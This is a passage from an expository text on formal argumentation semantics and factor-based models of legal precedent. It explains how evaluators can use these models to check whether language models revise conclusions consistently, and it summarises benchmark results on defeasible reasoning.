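| Signed, aged 16 | B attacks A | F(∅) = {B}, F({B}) = {B} | Need not pay |
| Signed, aged 16, coat is a necessary | B attacks A, C attacks B | F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C} | Must pay |

At the third stage, C goes in first because it has no attackers. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so C defends A and A goes in next. B stays out because nothing defends it against C.

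The same calculation applies when more facts are added. If the buyer turns out to have a wardrobe full of coats, this adds an argument D, which attacks C. The grounded extension is now {B, D}, and the expected answer is "need not pay".

Argument A is available at every stage, even when it loses. New knowledge never removes an argument and only makes new ones possible (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007, *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*). But it can change which arguments survive, so people can withdraw conclusions even if every argument uses ordinary deductive steps, as Hunter (2018) notes in *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation*.

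A new argument can affect A only through a chain of attacks that leads to A. A fact that starts no such chain, such as the colour of the ink, is irrelevant to A and leaves the expected answer unchanged.

The calculation can also leave a question open. If the expert who identified the signature was unqualified and the shop has no other evidence, argument A fails and no other argument replaces it. The expected answer is then "undecided", unless the question includes a rule about the burden of proof.

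### When neither argument wins

Richard Nixon, the Quaker and Republican in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test, is the usual example of a tie. The arguments for and against his being a pacifist attack each other, so the empty set defends neither, and the grounded extension is empty.

Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are admissible sets not contained in any larger admissible set. Nixon's case has two, one containing each argument. A semantics is a method for choosing which sets of arguments to accept. Under grounded semantics, the only expected answer is "undecided". Under preferred semantics, a credulous reasoner may settle on either extension, so "pacifist" and "not a pacifist" are both defensible. A sceptical reasoner accepts only the arguments that appear in both extensions, and in this case there are none.

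Sceptical reasoners can disagree too. Dung noted that the arguments common to all preferred extensions need not match the grounded extension. Suppose an expert identifies the signature on the contract, so the buyer must pay. A colleague reports seeing the expert drunk at work that day, which undercuts the identification. One acquaintance says the colleague spent the whole day in Paris, and another says she spent it in Rome.

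The two acquaintances contradict each other, but either story would mean that the colleague could not have seen the expert. There are two preferred extensions, one with the Paris story and one with the Rome story, and both include the argument for payment. A sceptical reasoner using preferred semantics therefore answers "must pay". Because every argument has an attacker, the grounded extension is empty, so the answer under grounded semantics is "undecided".

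Both answers are reasonable. If either acquaintance is right, the colleague's report is worthless, but at least one acquaintance is wrong, and perhaps both are. An evaluator who computes only the grounded extension would count "must pay" as an error without good reason. Telling the model to answer "undecided" when two arguments tie does not fully solve this, because the tie is about where the colleague was and the question is about payment.

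The evaluator can either specify the semantics in the question or accept every answer that a reasonable semantics allows. To specify grounded semantics in plain language, the evaluator might write "rely on an argument only if you can answer every objection to it without taking sides in an unresolved dispute".

Accepting several answers still leaves something to test, because some combinations of answers are indefensible. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective that shares its title with Dung's paper and appeared 25 years later, gives a medical example. Guidelines recommend one drug, while a recent trial favours another. Some experts consider the trial's evidence insufficient, and others consider it sufficient. There are three preferred extensions:

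- the guideline drug, with the trial's evidence insufficient
- the guideline drug, with the trial's evidence sufficient
- the trial drug, with the trial's evidence sufficient

A model may therefore recommend either drug and take either view of the trial. But it should not recommend the second drug because of the trial while judging the trial's evidence insufficient. Whichever answers the model gives, at least one extension must contain them all.

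New information can also break a tie. In an example from Hunter, a patient with high blood pressure could take a diuretic or a beta-blocker, but not both. Without more information, the grounded extension contains neither recommendation. If the patient turns out to have emphysema, which rules out beta-blockers, the extension includes the argument for the diuretic. A model is then right to change its answer from "undecided" to "diuretic", even though it has no new argument for the diuretic.

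### Building arguments from rules

Dung's method starts from a list of attacks and does not explain how to find them. ASPIC+ derives them from rules and premises, as Modgil and Prakken (2013) describe in their tutorial, *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*. Strict rules, written with →, guarantee their conclusions. Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, only create a presumption. Premises are either axioms, which nobody may challenge, or ordinary premises, which are open to attack.

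The coat example might use these rules:

- aged 16 → minor
- **d1:** signed ⇒ must pay
- **d2:** minor ⇒ need not pay
- **d3:** necessary ⇒ d2 does not apply

Besides rebutting and undercutting, ASPIC+ has a third kind of attack, undermining, which contradicts an ordinary premise. For example, the buyer's full wardrobe undermines an argument with the premise that the buyer needs a coat.

Nobody can attack a strict step directly. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find fault with something earlier in the argument.

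ASPIC+ also distinguishes an attack from a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if its target is stronger, while an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the ranking. At the second stage of the coat example, the arguments from the signature and from age rebut each other, and the argument from age wins only because d2 ranks above d1. If the evaluator omits the ranking, the two arguments tie and the calculation gives "undecided". At the third stage, the answer is "must pay" with or without the ranking, because the undercutter removes the argument from age.

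Arguments often use several rules, so the evaluator also has to decide how to compare whole arguments. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rule in each argument. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and ordinary premises, so one weak step can make an argument weak. Modgil and Prakken show the difference with two examples of the same form.

In the first example, a professor is snoring in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but it may not deny access to professors. The rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest of the three, and the rule about denying access to people who misbehave is the strongest. The last-link principle compares only the two rules about access, so the library may turn the professor away. The weakest-link principle also considers the rule about snoring,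 so the professor may stay if the premise that the person is snoring is also weaker than the premise that the person is a professor.

In the second example, someone was born in Scotland and loves fitness. People born in Scotland are usually Scottish, and Scottish people usually like whisky, but fitness lovers usually don't. The rankings are the same as before. We conclude that this person likes whisky if we use the last-link principle, and that they don't if we use the weakest-link principle.

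Modgil and Prakken report the view that last-link comparison suits legal and other normative rules, because the library example is a conflict between two rules about access. In the whisky example, they find it reasonable that doubt about whether the person is Scottish should carry over to the conclusion, which favours weakest-link comparison.

This is a sensible guide, but legal questions often include both kinds of reasoning. Whether the signature is genuine is a question of evidence, while whether a 16-year-old signer must pay is a question of law. An evaluator who adds a ranking to a question should therefore explain how to use it. If the two principles give different answers and the question doesn't specify which principle to use, the evaluator should accept both answers.

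### What must hold in any one set of facts

The calculation gives an expected answer for each version of a question. The answers to different questions about the same version must also meet some requirements, which Caminada and Amgoud call rationality postulates. They proposed these after finding that several argumentation systems gave absurd results.

In the main example, John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He also often stays out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not. An early version of ASPIC accepted neither conclusion about whether John has a wife, because the arguments for them conflicted. But it had no argument against "married" or "bachelor", so it accepted both.

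There are three postulates:

- **Direct consistency:** The accepted conclusions never include both a claim and its opposite.
- **Closure:** If a strict rule applies to accepted conclusions, its result is also an accepted conclusion.
- **Indirect consistency:** Applying strict rules to the accepted conclusions never leads to a contradiction.

In John's case, the early system satisfied direct consistency but violated closure and indirect consistency. Any system that satisfies closure and direct consistency also satisfies indirect consistency.

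One repair is to add the transposition of each strict rule. For example, the rule that every bachelor lacks a wife gives the rule that anyone who has a wife is not a bachelor. The argument that John is married now leads to an argument that he is not a bachelor, and the argument that he is a bachelor leads to an argument that he is not married. Under grounded semantics, the system then accepts neither that he is married nor that he is a bachelor. Transposing strict rules is safe because they have no exceptions, but transposing defeasible rules would bring back the problems with contraposition.

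Modgil and Prakken give conditions under which ASPIC+ satisfies these postulates and one more postulate, that anyone who accepts an argument must accept all its parts. The axioms must not contradict each other, the strict rules must include their transpositions or something equivalent, and the ranking of arguments must meet some technical conditions.

An evaluator can check whether a model's answers satisfy the postulates by asking it several questions about the same facts. If the question defines a bachelor as a man without a wife, a model that concludes John is a bachelor should not also conclude that he has a wife. Because this check doesn't compare answers from before and after an update, it never flags a warranted reversal as an error, but it also can't detect a failure to revise.

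A reasoner who accepts every conclusion above some probability threshold can accept several that cannot all be true, as in Pollock's lottery. This violates indirect consistency, but it can happen only when a strict rule combines several conclusions. If every strict rule has a single premise, as in John's case, a reasoner with any threshold above 50% satisfies all three postulates.

An evaluator can therefore require direct consistency and closure under single-premise rules from any model that accepts only conclusions that are more likely than not. A person should review violations that involve several premises, unless the question asks for a set of conclusions that can all be true together.

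Researchers have since added requirements to keep one dispute from affecting unrelated ones. If arguments can use every classical inference, someone could combine the two contradictory arguments about Nixon into an argument that the buyer of the coat need not pay. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) left open when ASPIC+ prevents this kind of interference. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) reported that no existing ASPIC-style system was known to prevent it under a credulous semantics while also satisfying the three earlier postulates and handling both preferences and undercutting without restricting rebuttals.

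A model's answer to a question about a coat should not change when an evaluator adds an unrelated dispute about Nixon. An evaluator who uses software to calculate the expected answers should check that the software meets the same requirement.

### How well language models do this

Early tests of language models on this kind of problem were small. In *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024) translated formal rules into sentences with "typically" and "unless". The sentences described an invented species so that the model could not rely on background knowledge. They gave GPT-4o eight patterns in four versions each. The model did well on simple chains of rules but failed all four versions of a pattern in which the outcome of one conflict affected the next.

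The most thorough test so far is *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026). It has 1,440 problems in twelve tasks, built from artificially generated sets of premises, rules and preferences. ASPIC+ software calculated the correct answers. Six tasks require analysis, such as finding which claims survive, explaining why one fails, or predicting which claims an update will change. In the other six, the model must add rules, premises or preferences that bring about a given result, and the software checks whether they do.

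They tested 18 models from five families: Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. They did not test Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. For some of the tested models, the table gives the share of problems each solved completely at its best setting.

| Model | All problems | Last-link | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 92.9% | 71.8% |
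| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 50.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 35.4% | 22.5% |

Models often gave answers that were mostly but not fully correct. When the task was to classify claims as justified, overruled or undecided, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 89.7 out of 100 for partial correctness, but classified every claim correctly in only 34.2% of problems. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.6 for partial correctness in explaining why a claim fails, but gave a complete explanation in only 57.5% of problems.

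Deveci and colleagues examined 11,671 failed analysis answers and found only six that were correct but in the wrong layout, so formatting was not the cause. The models' errors also tended to cluster in particular problems, so they were not occasional random slips. An evaluator who asks about one claim per problem could therefore get a much better impression of a model than one who asks about all the claims together.

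In the task closest to a consistency check, models must identify which claims change after an update and what they change to. An answer must include every change and no others, so both failures to revise and unwarranted reversals count as errors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got the whole answer right in 46.7% of these problems, Qwen3.5 27B in 15.0% and GPT-OSS 120B in 5.0%.

The models in the table all did better with last-link comparison, but this is weak evidence that weakest-link comparison is harder, because the two groups contained different problems. When explaining why claims fail, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash actually did better with weakest-link comparison, scoring 73.3% against 28.3%. In a fairer test, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, answered the same problems under both principles. Switching 60 weakest-link problems to last-link raised its accuracy from 16.7% to 26.7%. Switching 60 last-link problems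 to weakest-link lowered it from 23.3% to 20.0%, which could be due to chance.

The answer key is reliable. The researchers recalculated 11,400 sets of rules with a second, independently written program, which gave the same status for every claim under grounded semantics and the same answers to all 600 questions about other semantics. The two programs treat duplicate rules differently, but in the runs the researchers checked, this never changed a model's overall score by more than 0.1 percentage points.

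Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on newly generated problems, rewarding it when the software confirmed its answers. Its success rate on problems it had not seen rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the improvement came from the six construction tasks, where the rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, compared with 16.4% to 26.6% on the analysis tasks. The model improved much more at producing a requested result than at working out what follows from a given set of arguments, the skill a consistency check tests.

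The benefits carried over unevenly to other tests. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 on LogicNMR, which both state their rules and exceptions explicitly. It rose by 2.0 points on defeasible inference in everyday language, partly because the trained model more often gave a readable answer. Belief-R tests whether a model gives up an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it, and the model almost never did so before or after training. On LogicBench's yes-or-no questions about nonmonotonic reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.0 points overall and by 6.3 points on reasoning about priorities.

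This was a single training run on one small model, so larger models might respond differently. But the result is a reason not to treat a high score on formal arguments as evidence that a model will revise its conclusions properly in ordinary language.

### Who decides what the arguments are

The main objection to this method is that the hard part comes before the calculation, when someone has to read the facts and the law, decide what the arguments are and rank them. Modgil and Prakken stress that ASPIC+ leaves its users free to choose the rules, premises and preferences. According to the 25-year retrospective, people leave much of their reasoning unstated in everyday conversation, and the listener has to fill it in. Two evaluators who fill it in differently can get different answers without either of them miscalculating.

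Even the coat example has this problem. Suppose argument A concludes that the buyer owes £120, the price in the contract. At the third stage, C defeats B, and A returns unchanged, so the calculation gives £120. But the buyer legally owes only a reasonable price, which may be less.

A better model keeps B as a successful attack on the contract price and adds a separate argument that the buyer owes a reasonable price because the coat is a necessary. Both models give "yes" to "Must the buyer pay for the coat?", but the worse one also gives "yes" to "Does the buyer owe £120?" Running a second program on the worse model's arguments would not reveal the fault, because it would calculate the same wrong answer.

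The usual reply is that a formal model at least lets other people inspect its assumptions. An evaluator who writes only "expected answer: £120" gives a reviewer little to check. If the evaluator writes out the arguments, a lawyer can see that A restores the full price and correct that. Someone who disagrees with the ranking of two rules can reverse it and see which answers change.

This reply does not show that the arguments are right, and it is weakest where experts disagree about the law. A calculated answer always depends on the arguments and rankings used to calculate it. Such an answer is still enough for many checks, because the evaluator can choose questions whose answers don't depend on the disputed parts.

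The evaluator can ask two people to write out the arguments independently, calculate the answers from both versions, and keep the questions where the answers match. For the other questions, the evaluator should add the missing assumption or accept more than one answer. It also helps to start from written rules and derive the attacks from them. Hunter distinguishes this from starting with a debate and working out the content of each argument, which depends more on the reader's interpretation.

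Language models can help with the drafting, but someone needs to check their work. In one ArgGYM task, models must turn a description in simple, controlled English into formal rules that give the same results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 67.5% of cases, Qwen3.8 27B in 34.2% and GPT-OSS 120B in 14.2%. Real contracts and witness statements are much messier than those descriptions.

The evaluator should record a source for each argument and ranking. For the coat, the sources are the common-law rule on minors and section 3 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*. When no statute or general rule ranks the competing arguments, the evaluator has to derive the ranking from how courts decided earlier disputes, for example with a factor-based model.

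## Working out what earlier cases require

Courts in common-law countries follow earlier decisions, called precedents. If a court has held that one side's reasons outweighed the other's, a later court facing the same balance of reasons should not hold the opposite. But no two disputes have exactly the same facts, so an evaluator needs a way to tell which differences allow a later court to decide differently.

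### From HYPO to Horty's models

The usual method describes each case by its factors, which are types of fact that favour one side. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom (2025) traces the idea to HYPO, a 1980s program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley that argued trade secret disputes. Trade secrets are hard to define exactly, so HYPO relied on features that strengthen or weaken a claim, such as how much outsiders know and how much the owner spent on developing the information. HYPO cited an earlier case for one side, answered it for the other, and then replied to the answer.

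CATO, a successor to HYPO, taught law students to argue in this way. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists its 26 factors, 13 for each side. The absence of a factor does not normally favour the other side. Where it does, CATO has a separate factor for the absence. For example, one factor favours a plaintiff who took security measures, and another counts against a plaintiff who took none. If the measures were too weak to help the plaintiff, neither factor applies.

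HYPO and CATO produced arguments for both sides. The philosopher John Horty wanted to know when earlier cases require a court to decide for one side. He set out one answer, the result model, in 2004, and added a second, the reason model, in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011).

### What a decision reveals

A case base is a set of decided cases, each recorded with its factors and outcome. In the reason model, the record also includes the court's reason, which is the set of the winner's factors that the court treated as sufficient. Suppose the case base contains one dispute about a trade secret, with three factors:

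- **p1**, for the plaintiff: the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff.
- **p2**, for the plaintiff: the plaintiff took security measures.
- **d1**, for the defendant: the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders.

The plaintiff won, and the court's reason was p1. The court therefore gave deception priority over disclosure, which we can write as {d1} < {p1}. A stronger set of plaintiff's factors must also outweigh d1, so {d1} < {p1, p2} follows as well. In general, if U is the winner's stated reason and D is the set of all the loser's factors in the case, the decision reveals that

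L < W whenever L ⊆ D and U ⊆ W.

L is a set of factors favoring the losing side in a case, W is a set favoring the winning side, and L < W means that W outweighs L. A case base is inconsistent if its decisions imply both L < W and W < L for some pair of sets. Under the reason model, a court with a consistent case base must keep it consistent. The earlier cases therefore require a ruling for one side when every possible ruling for the other would create an inconsistency.

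The result model ignores the stated reason and sets U to all the winner's factors. This precedent therefore gives only {d1} < {p1, p2}, since deception might not have been enough without the security measures. The model enforces the a fortiori constraint, under which a court must decide a new case the same way as an earlier one if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won.

### Four new cases

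Each new case below starts from the precedent and changes one or two factors. The two new factors are p3, that the defendant bribed an employee, and d2, that competitors could reverse-engineer the product.

| Change to the precedent | Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add p3 | p1, p2, p3, d1 | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| Add d2 | p1, p2, d1, d2 | Either side may win | Either side may win |
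| Remove p2 | p1, d1 | Either side may win | Plaintiff must win |
| Remove p2, add d2 | p1, d1, d2 | Either side may win | Either side may win |

Adding the bribe only strengthens the plaintiff's case. A ruling for the defendant would have to rest on disclosure (d1) and would imply that disclosure outweighs deception, security measures and bribery together, but the precedent shows that it doesn't outweigh even deception alone.

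Adding d2 frees the court to find for the defendant, because the earlier court never weighed deception against reverse engineering, but the court's reason must include d2. If it relies on d1 alone, it implies {p1, p2} < {d1} and contradicts the precedent. A language model that finds for the defendant "because the plaintiff disclosed the secret" has therefore reached a permitted outcome for a reason the precedent rules out, and an evaluator who checks only the outcome will miss the error.

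The two models differ once the security measures are removed. Under the reason model, the plaintiff must still win, because the earlier court treated deception as sufficient and d1 is still the only factor favoring the defendant. The result model leaves the court free to decide either way, because the new case is weaker for the plaintiff than the precedent was.

An evaluator can easily get this change wrong when writing the question. Replacing "the plaintiff took security measures" with "the plaintiff took no security measures" removes a factor for the plaintiff and adds one for the defendant, so neither model forces a result, as in the last row of the table.

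Van Woerkom shows how to turn one model into the other by deleting from each precedent any of the winner's factors that were not part of the reason, then applying the result model to what remains. Here that means deleting p2, which leaves only p1 and d1 in the precedent.

### When a reversal is an error

The reason model supplies an invariant in the form P implies Q:

- **P:** The new case has every factor in the earlier court's reason, and no factor for the earlier loser that the precedent lacked.
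- **Q:** The same side wins.

A reversal is an error only if every difference between the cases either favours the earlier winner or leaves the priority of the stated reason intact. The bribe favours the earlier winner. The loss of the security measures doesn't favour the earlier winner, but the stated reason, deception, still outranks disclosure. Reverse engineering neither favours the earlier winner nor leaves that priority intact, so a reversal is allowed.

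This replaces the general ban on reversals with a ban in one direction. Once a program has found for one side, adding factors for that side or removing factors for the other must not change the result. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) calls this two-way monotonicity and states it as a condition that any program for classifying cases can meet or fail.

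When it is unclear which factors the earlier court relied on, the evaluator should use the result model. Whenever a precedent forces an outcome under the result model, it forces the same outcome under the reason model, so the result model raises fewer false alarms. But it will also miss some errors, such as a ruling for the defendant after p2 is removed.

Neither model determines who should win when precedent leaves the court free to decide either way. An evaluator who uses only these models should then accept either answer, and cannot report a failure to revise or an unwarranted reversal. If the "precedent" is the system's own earlier answer rather than a court's decision, a violation shows that the two answers conflict, but not which is wrong.

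The invariant also depends on how to treat factors that were unknown in the precedent. In the table, d2 was absent from the precedent. Suppose instead that nobody knew whether competitors could reverse-engineer the product. Van Woerkom treats such a decision as showing that the known factors were enough, so the plaintiff must still win a later case in which d2 is present. That interpretation is demanding, because a lawyer could reply that the earlier court never considered reverse engineering. The evaluator should avoid testing unknown factors unless the question explains how to treat them.

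### Distinguishing and its limit

A court distinguishes an earlier case when it declines to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way. A lawyer for the side that lost the earlier case can point to a factor favoring the winner that the new case lacks, or to a factor favoring the loser that the earlier case lacked. Under the result model, either difference frees the court from that precedent, but under the reason model, a factor missing from the new case does so only if it was part of the stated reason for the earlier decision.

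Lawyers often describe distinguishing as narrowing a rule. The first court's rule was "a plaintiff wins if the defendant used deception". A later court might change it to "a plaintiff wins if the defendant used deception, unless competitors could reverse-engineer the product". According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, the later court may only add restrictions to the rule, and the new rule must still produce the original outcomes in the cases that relied on the original rule. The narrowed rule here meets both conditions, since nothing in the first case suggested that competitors could reverse-engineer the product.

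A difference from one precedent is not always enough to justify a different outcome, because the new ruling has to be consistent with the whole case base. Suppose there is a second precedent with factors p1, d1 and d2, which the plaintiff won because of p1. A court facing p1, p2, d1 and d2 can distinguish the first precedent, but in the second, deception outweighed disclosure and reverse engineering together, so the plaintiff must win. An evaluator should accept either answer from a model given only the first precedent, but only a win for the plaintiff from a model given both.

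A court that distinguishes a precedent also creates one. Suppose that, with only the original precedent to follow, a court finds for the defendant on p1, p2, d1 and d2 because of d2. The court has now ranked reverse engineering above deception and security measures together. A later case with p1, d1 and d2 is even weaker for the plaintiff, so the defendant must win that too. A system that decides the first case for the defendant and the second for the plaintiff is inconsistent, even though the original precedent allowed either outcome in each case.

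### Factors that come in degrees

Some facts are more informative as amounts than as yes-or-no factors. Van Woerkom uses the example of judging whether someone is likely to reoffend. Suppose a court considers a 20-year-old with 10 previous convictions to be at high risk. If the only relevant factor is "has a criminal record", the precedent would also require a finding of high risk for a 20-year-old with one conviction, and a sensible distinction between the two would count as an error.

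HYPO already allowed for such amounts, known as dimensions, and Horty later added them to the result model. Each dimension orders its values by how strongly they favour an outcome. More convictions and a lower age both favour a finding of high risk. The precedent therefore covers anyone aged 20 or under with at least 10 convictions, if the other dimensions are no less favourable to that finding.

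P therefore becomes stricter, because every amount must be at least as favourable to the earlier outcome as it was in the precedent. The precedent doesn't cover a 21-year-old with 40 convictions, since the model has no way to weigh years against convictions. A finding of low risk might be a bad decision, but this invariant can't show that.

The orders are also assumptions. The model assumes that the direction of each dimension doesn't depend on the values of the others. Van Woerkom repeats a counterexample from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging but together may be a reason to go. If two facts interact like this, a check that considers them separately can require the wrong answer. The evaluator should look for such combinations before running the check.

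### Intermediate factors

Courts usually reach an outcome through intermediate conclusions. CATO represented these in a hierarchy, with detailed factors at the bottom and legal issues at the top. Its two main issues were whether the information was a trade secret and whether the defendant had misappropriated it.

Bench-Capon shows how the issues affect the use of a real case, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The plaintiff won even though others could easily have duplicated the recipe. In a hypothetical new dispute, the defendant bribed an employee to get the plaintiff's information. The plaintiff had protected it with security measures, but competitors could have found it by reverse engineering. The new plaintiff wants to cite *Mason* to show that the information can be a trade secret even though competitors could have reverse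 engineered it.

*Mason* remains useful for deciding whether the information was a trade secret, even though the misappropriation there was a breach of confidence, not bribery. That difference lets the defendant distinguish *Mason* if we compare the whole cases, but it has no bearing on trade-secret status. The plaintiff also has to prove misappropriation, so *Mason* doesn't require a decision in the plaintiff's favor.

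Intermediate factors make more precedents relevant but limit what each one requires. Q becomes "the court reaches the same finding on this issue" instead of "the same side wins". A model may follow *Mason* on the trade secret issue and still find for the defendant, as long as it does so because of another issue.

The defendant could also distinguish *Mason* because the product in that case was unique. Under the result model, this difference is enough to free the court from following *Mason*. Bench-Capon instead applies the reason model, because the *Mason* court did not mention uniqueness when it explained its view of duplication. He also had to list security measures under a second issue, the value of the information, to make the analysis fit. Another evaluator could reasonably make different choices, so the record of a check should include the assumed reason and show which factors were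 assigned to which issues.

### When precedents conflict

The models so far assume a consistent case base, but real courts sometimes contradict each other. When they do, the case base is already inconsistent, so no new decision can satisfy a requirement to keep it consistent. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a court should add no new inconsistencies.

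One example is about people who moved abroad and want to change the country where they pay income tax. The home country opposes each request.

| Person | Factors for the home country | Factors for the person | Winner and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | Only one month abroad | Permanent job abroad | Home country, because of the short stay |
| Mrs B | Only one month abroad | Permanent job and bank account abroad | Mrs B, because of the job |
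| Mr C | Only one month abroad, house in the home country | Permanent job abroad | To be decided |

The first two decisions conflict, because one ranks the short stay above the job and the other does the reverse. Mr C still can't choose the precedent he prefers. He owned a house in his home country and Mrs B did not, so his case is weaker than hers. The home country's case against him is also stronger than its case against Mr A, so the home country must win.

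Canavotto proves that this pattern holds in general. The rule forbids a decision exactly when at least one precedent conflicts with it and none supports it. A precedent supports a decision if it went the same way for a reason that the new decision includes, and if the losing side had every factor it has in the new case. Canavotto also proves that the rule always leaves a court at least one permitted decision, so it cannot require both sides to win.

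This further narrows the evaluator's invariant. A reversal that contradicts one precedent is not an error if another precedent supports it. For example, if Mr C had not owned the house, a ruling for either side would have been permissible.

The test is also practical to run. With CATO's 26 factors, a direct search for new inconsistencies would have to consider about 67 million pairs of opposing reasons. Canavotto's method instead compares the proposed decision with each precedent, so a case base of 100 cases requires considering at most 200 pairs.

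When both outcomes are permissible, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that contradicts fewer precedents and has at least as many supporting it. That may help a court choose, but it is a weak basis for calling the other answer a mistake, because two decisions by a local court would count for more than one by the country's highest court.

### Hierarchy, time and overruling

A precedent's authority depends on which court decided it and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds court hierarchy and timing to the factor approach. A precedent binds a court only if it is relevant, came earlier, and comes from a court whose decisions bind that court. It stops being binding if a court with the power to overrule it later does so by deciding a case the opposite way. A decision also isn't binding if the court made it *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding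 precedent.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example of two conflicting cases about trade secrets. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures and competitors could reverse-engineer the product. The plaintiff in the earlier case had disclosed the secret but won. The plaintiff in the later case had disclosed nothing and was the victim of deception, but lost despite having a stronger case.

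A new case combines all four factors: security measures, deception, disclosure and reverse engineering. The result model requires a decision for the plaintiff based on the earlier case and for the defendant based on the later one. The factors alone cannot resolve this conflict, but knowing which courts decided the two cases may. In the table, the higher court's decision prevails, or the more recent decision if the courts are of equal rank. The table assumes that the new case is before the High Court of England and Wales.

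| Court in the earlier case (plaintiff won) | Court in the later case (defendant won) | Who should win the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal | County Court | The plaintiff, because County Court decisions don't bind other courts |
| Court of Appeal | Supreme Court | The defendant, because the Supreme Court overruled the earlier decision |
| Supreme Court | Court of Appeal | The plaintiff, because the Court of Appeal cannot overrule the Supreme Court |
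| Supreme Court | Supreme Court | The defendant, if the Supreme Court was departing from its earlier decision |

The last row has a condition because the Supreme Court normally treats its own decisions as binding but may depart from them. The 2024 model records whether the court could do so in a particular case, while in the 2025 model the court isn't bound by its own decisions.

P must therefore include the court, date and later history of each precedent. A model that concludes that the plaintiff wins under one year's law and the defendant wins under the next year's may be right both times, if the Supreme Court overruled the precedent in between. Dates matter even without overruling. Di Florio and colleagues point out that a court cannot follow a decision from the same day or week if its reasons are still unpublished. An evaluator should not expect a model to treat such a decision as binding.

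### Adding a case that changes nothing

Some new decisions added to a case base only confirm what earlier ones already required. Adding such a decision should not change the answer to any other case. This is a version of cautious monotonicity, the rule that confirming an existing conclusion should not remove any others.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) prove in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* that a program called AA-CBR breaks this rule. AA-CBR treats each past case as an argument and ignores past cases with features that the new case lacks. A more specific case attacks a less specific one with the opposite outcome. The program starts from a default outcome and keeps it only if the default is in the grounded extension, the set of arguments that survive under Dung's method.

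In their example, the default is "not guilty", and there are four past cases:

- homicide: guilty
- homicide in self-defence: not guilty
- defamation: guilty
- defamation by a true allegation: not guilty

One defendant committed homicide in self-defence and also defamed someone. AA-CBR returns "guilty" because nothing excuses the defamation. It returns "not guilty" for a second defendant who did the same but whose allegation was true, because both acts then have an excuse.

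Suppose a court tries the first defendant, reaches the guilty verdict that AA-CBR predicted, and the case is added to the case base. AA-CBR now predicts a guilty verdict for the second defendant too. The added case is more specific than "homicide in self-defence: not guilty" and has the opposite outcome, so it attacks and defeats that case. The original homicide case is then no longer defeated, so it defeats the default. As a result, self-defence no longer excuses the second defendant's homicide, even though the first defendant's guilty verdict was for defamation.

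Part of the problem is that the example records one verdict for two separate charges. If the case base recorded a verdict for each charge, the defamation verdict would have no effect on self-defence. But Paulino-Passos and Toni found the same fault when they used 32 trade-secret cases from earlier research. They constructed two new cases that were identical except that the second included a disclosure to outsiders. AA-CBR predicted a win for the plaintiff in the first and for the defendant in the second. After they added the first case with its predicted outcome, the prediction for the second changed to the plaintiff. A plaintiff's lawyer with both cases could have won the second by having the court decide the first one beforehand.

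They repair the program by building the case base in order, from the least specific cases to the most specific, and leaving out any case whose outcome the program already predicts. The program already predicts the guilty verdict in the first trial, so that case never enters the case base and the second defendant remains "not guilty". They prove that the repaired program satisfies cautious monotonicity. AA-CBR always chooses one of two outcomes and cannot suspend judgment, as the person in the example of the three composers did about Satie. For such programs, cautious and rational monotonicity are equivalent, so the repaired program satisfies rational monotonicity too.

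The repair also handles contradictory records. If two cases have identical features and opposite outcomes, it keeps the one whose outcome differs from the current prediction. For example, if there is one guilty and one not-guilty verdict for plain homicide, and the default is "not guilty", it keeps the guilty verdict. This method has little to do with law, since it ignores which court was higher and which decision came later.

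The result model doesn't need this repair. If a new case is at least as strong for the winning side as a precedent, and a third case is at least as strong for that side as the new one, then the third case is also at least as strong as the precedent. The precedent therefore already forced the third case's outcome, so recording the new case changes nothing.

Under the reason model, a predictable outcome can still change the law if the court gives a new reason. In the case with the added bribe, the original precedent already requires the plaintiff to win. But if the court bases its decision on the security measures alone, it reveals the priority {d1} < {p2}, which no earlier court had decided. A later plaintiff with only p2 against d1 must now win, whereas before this decision either side could have won.

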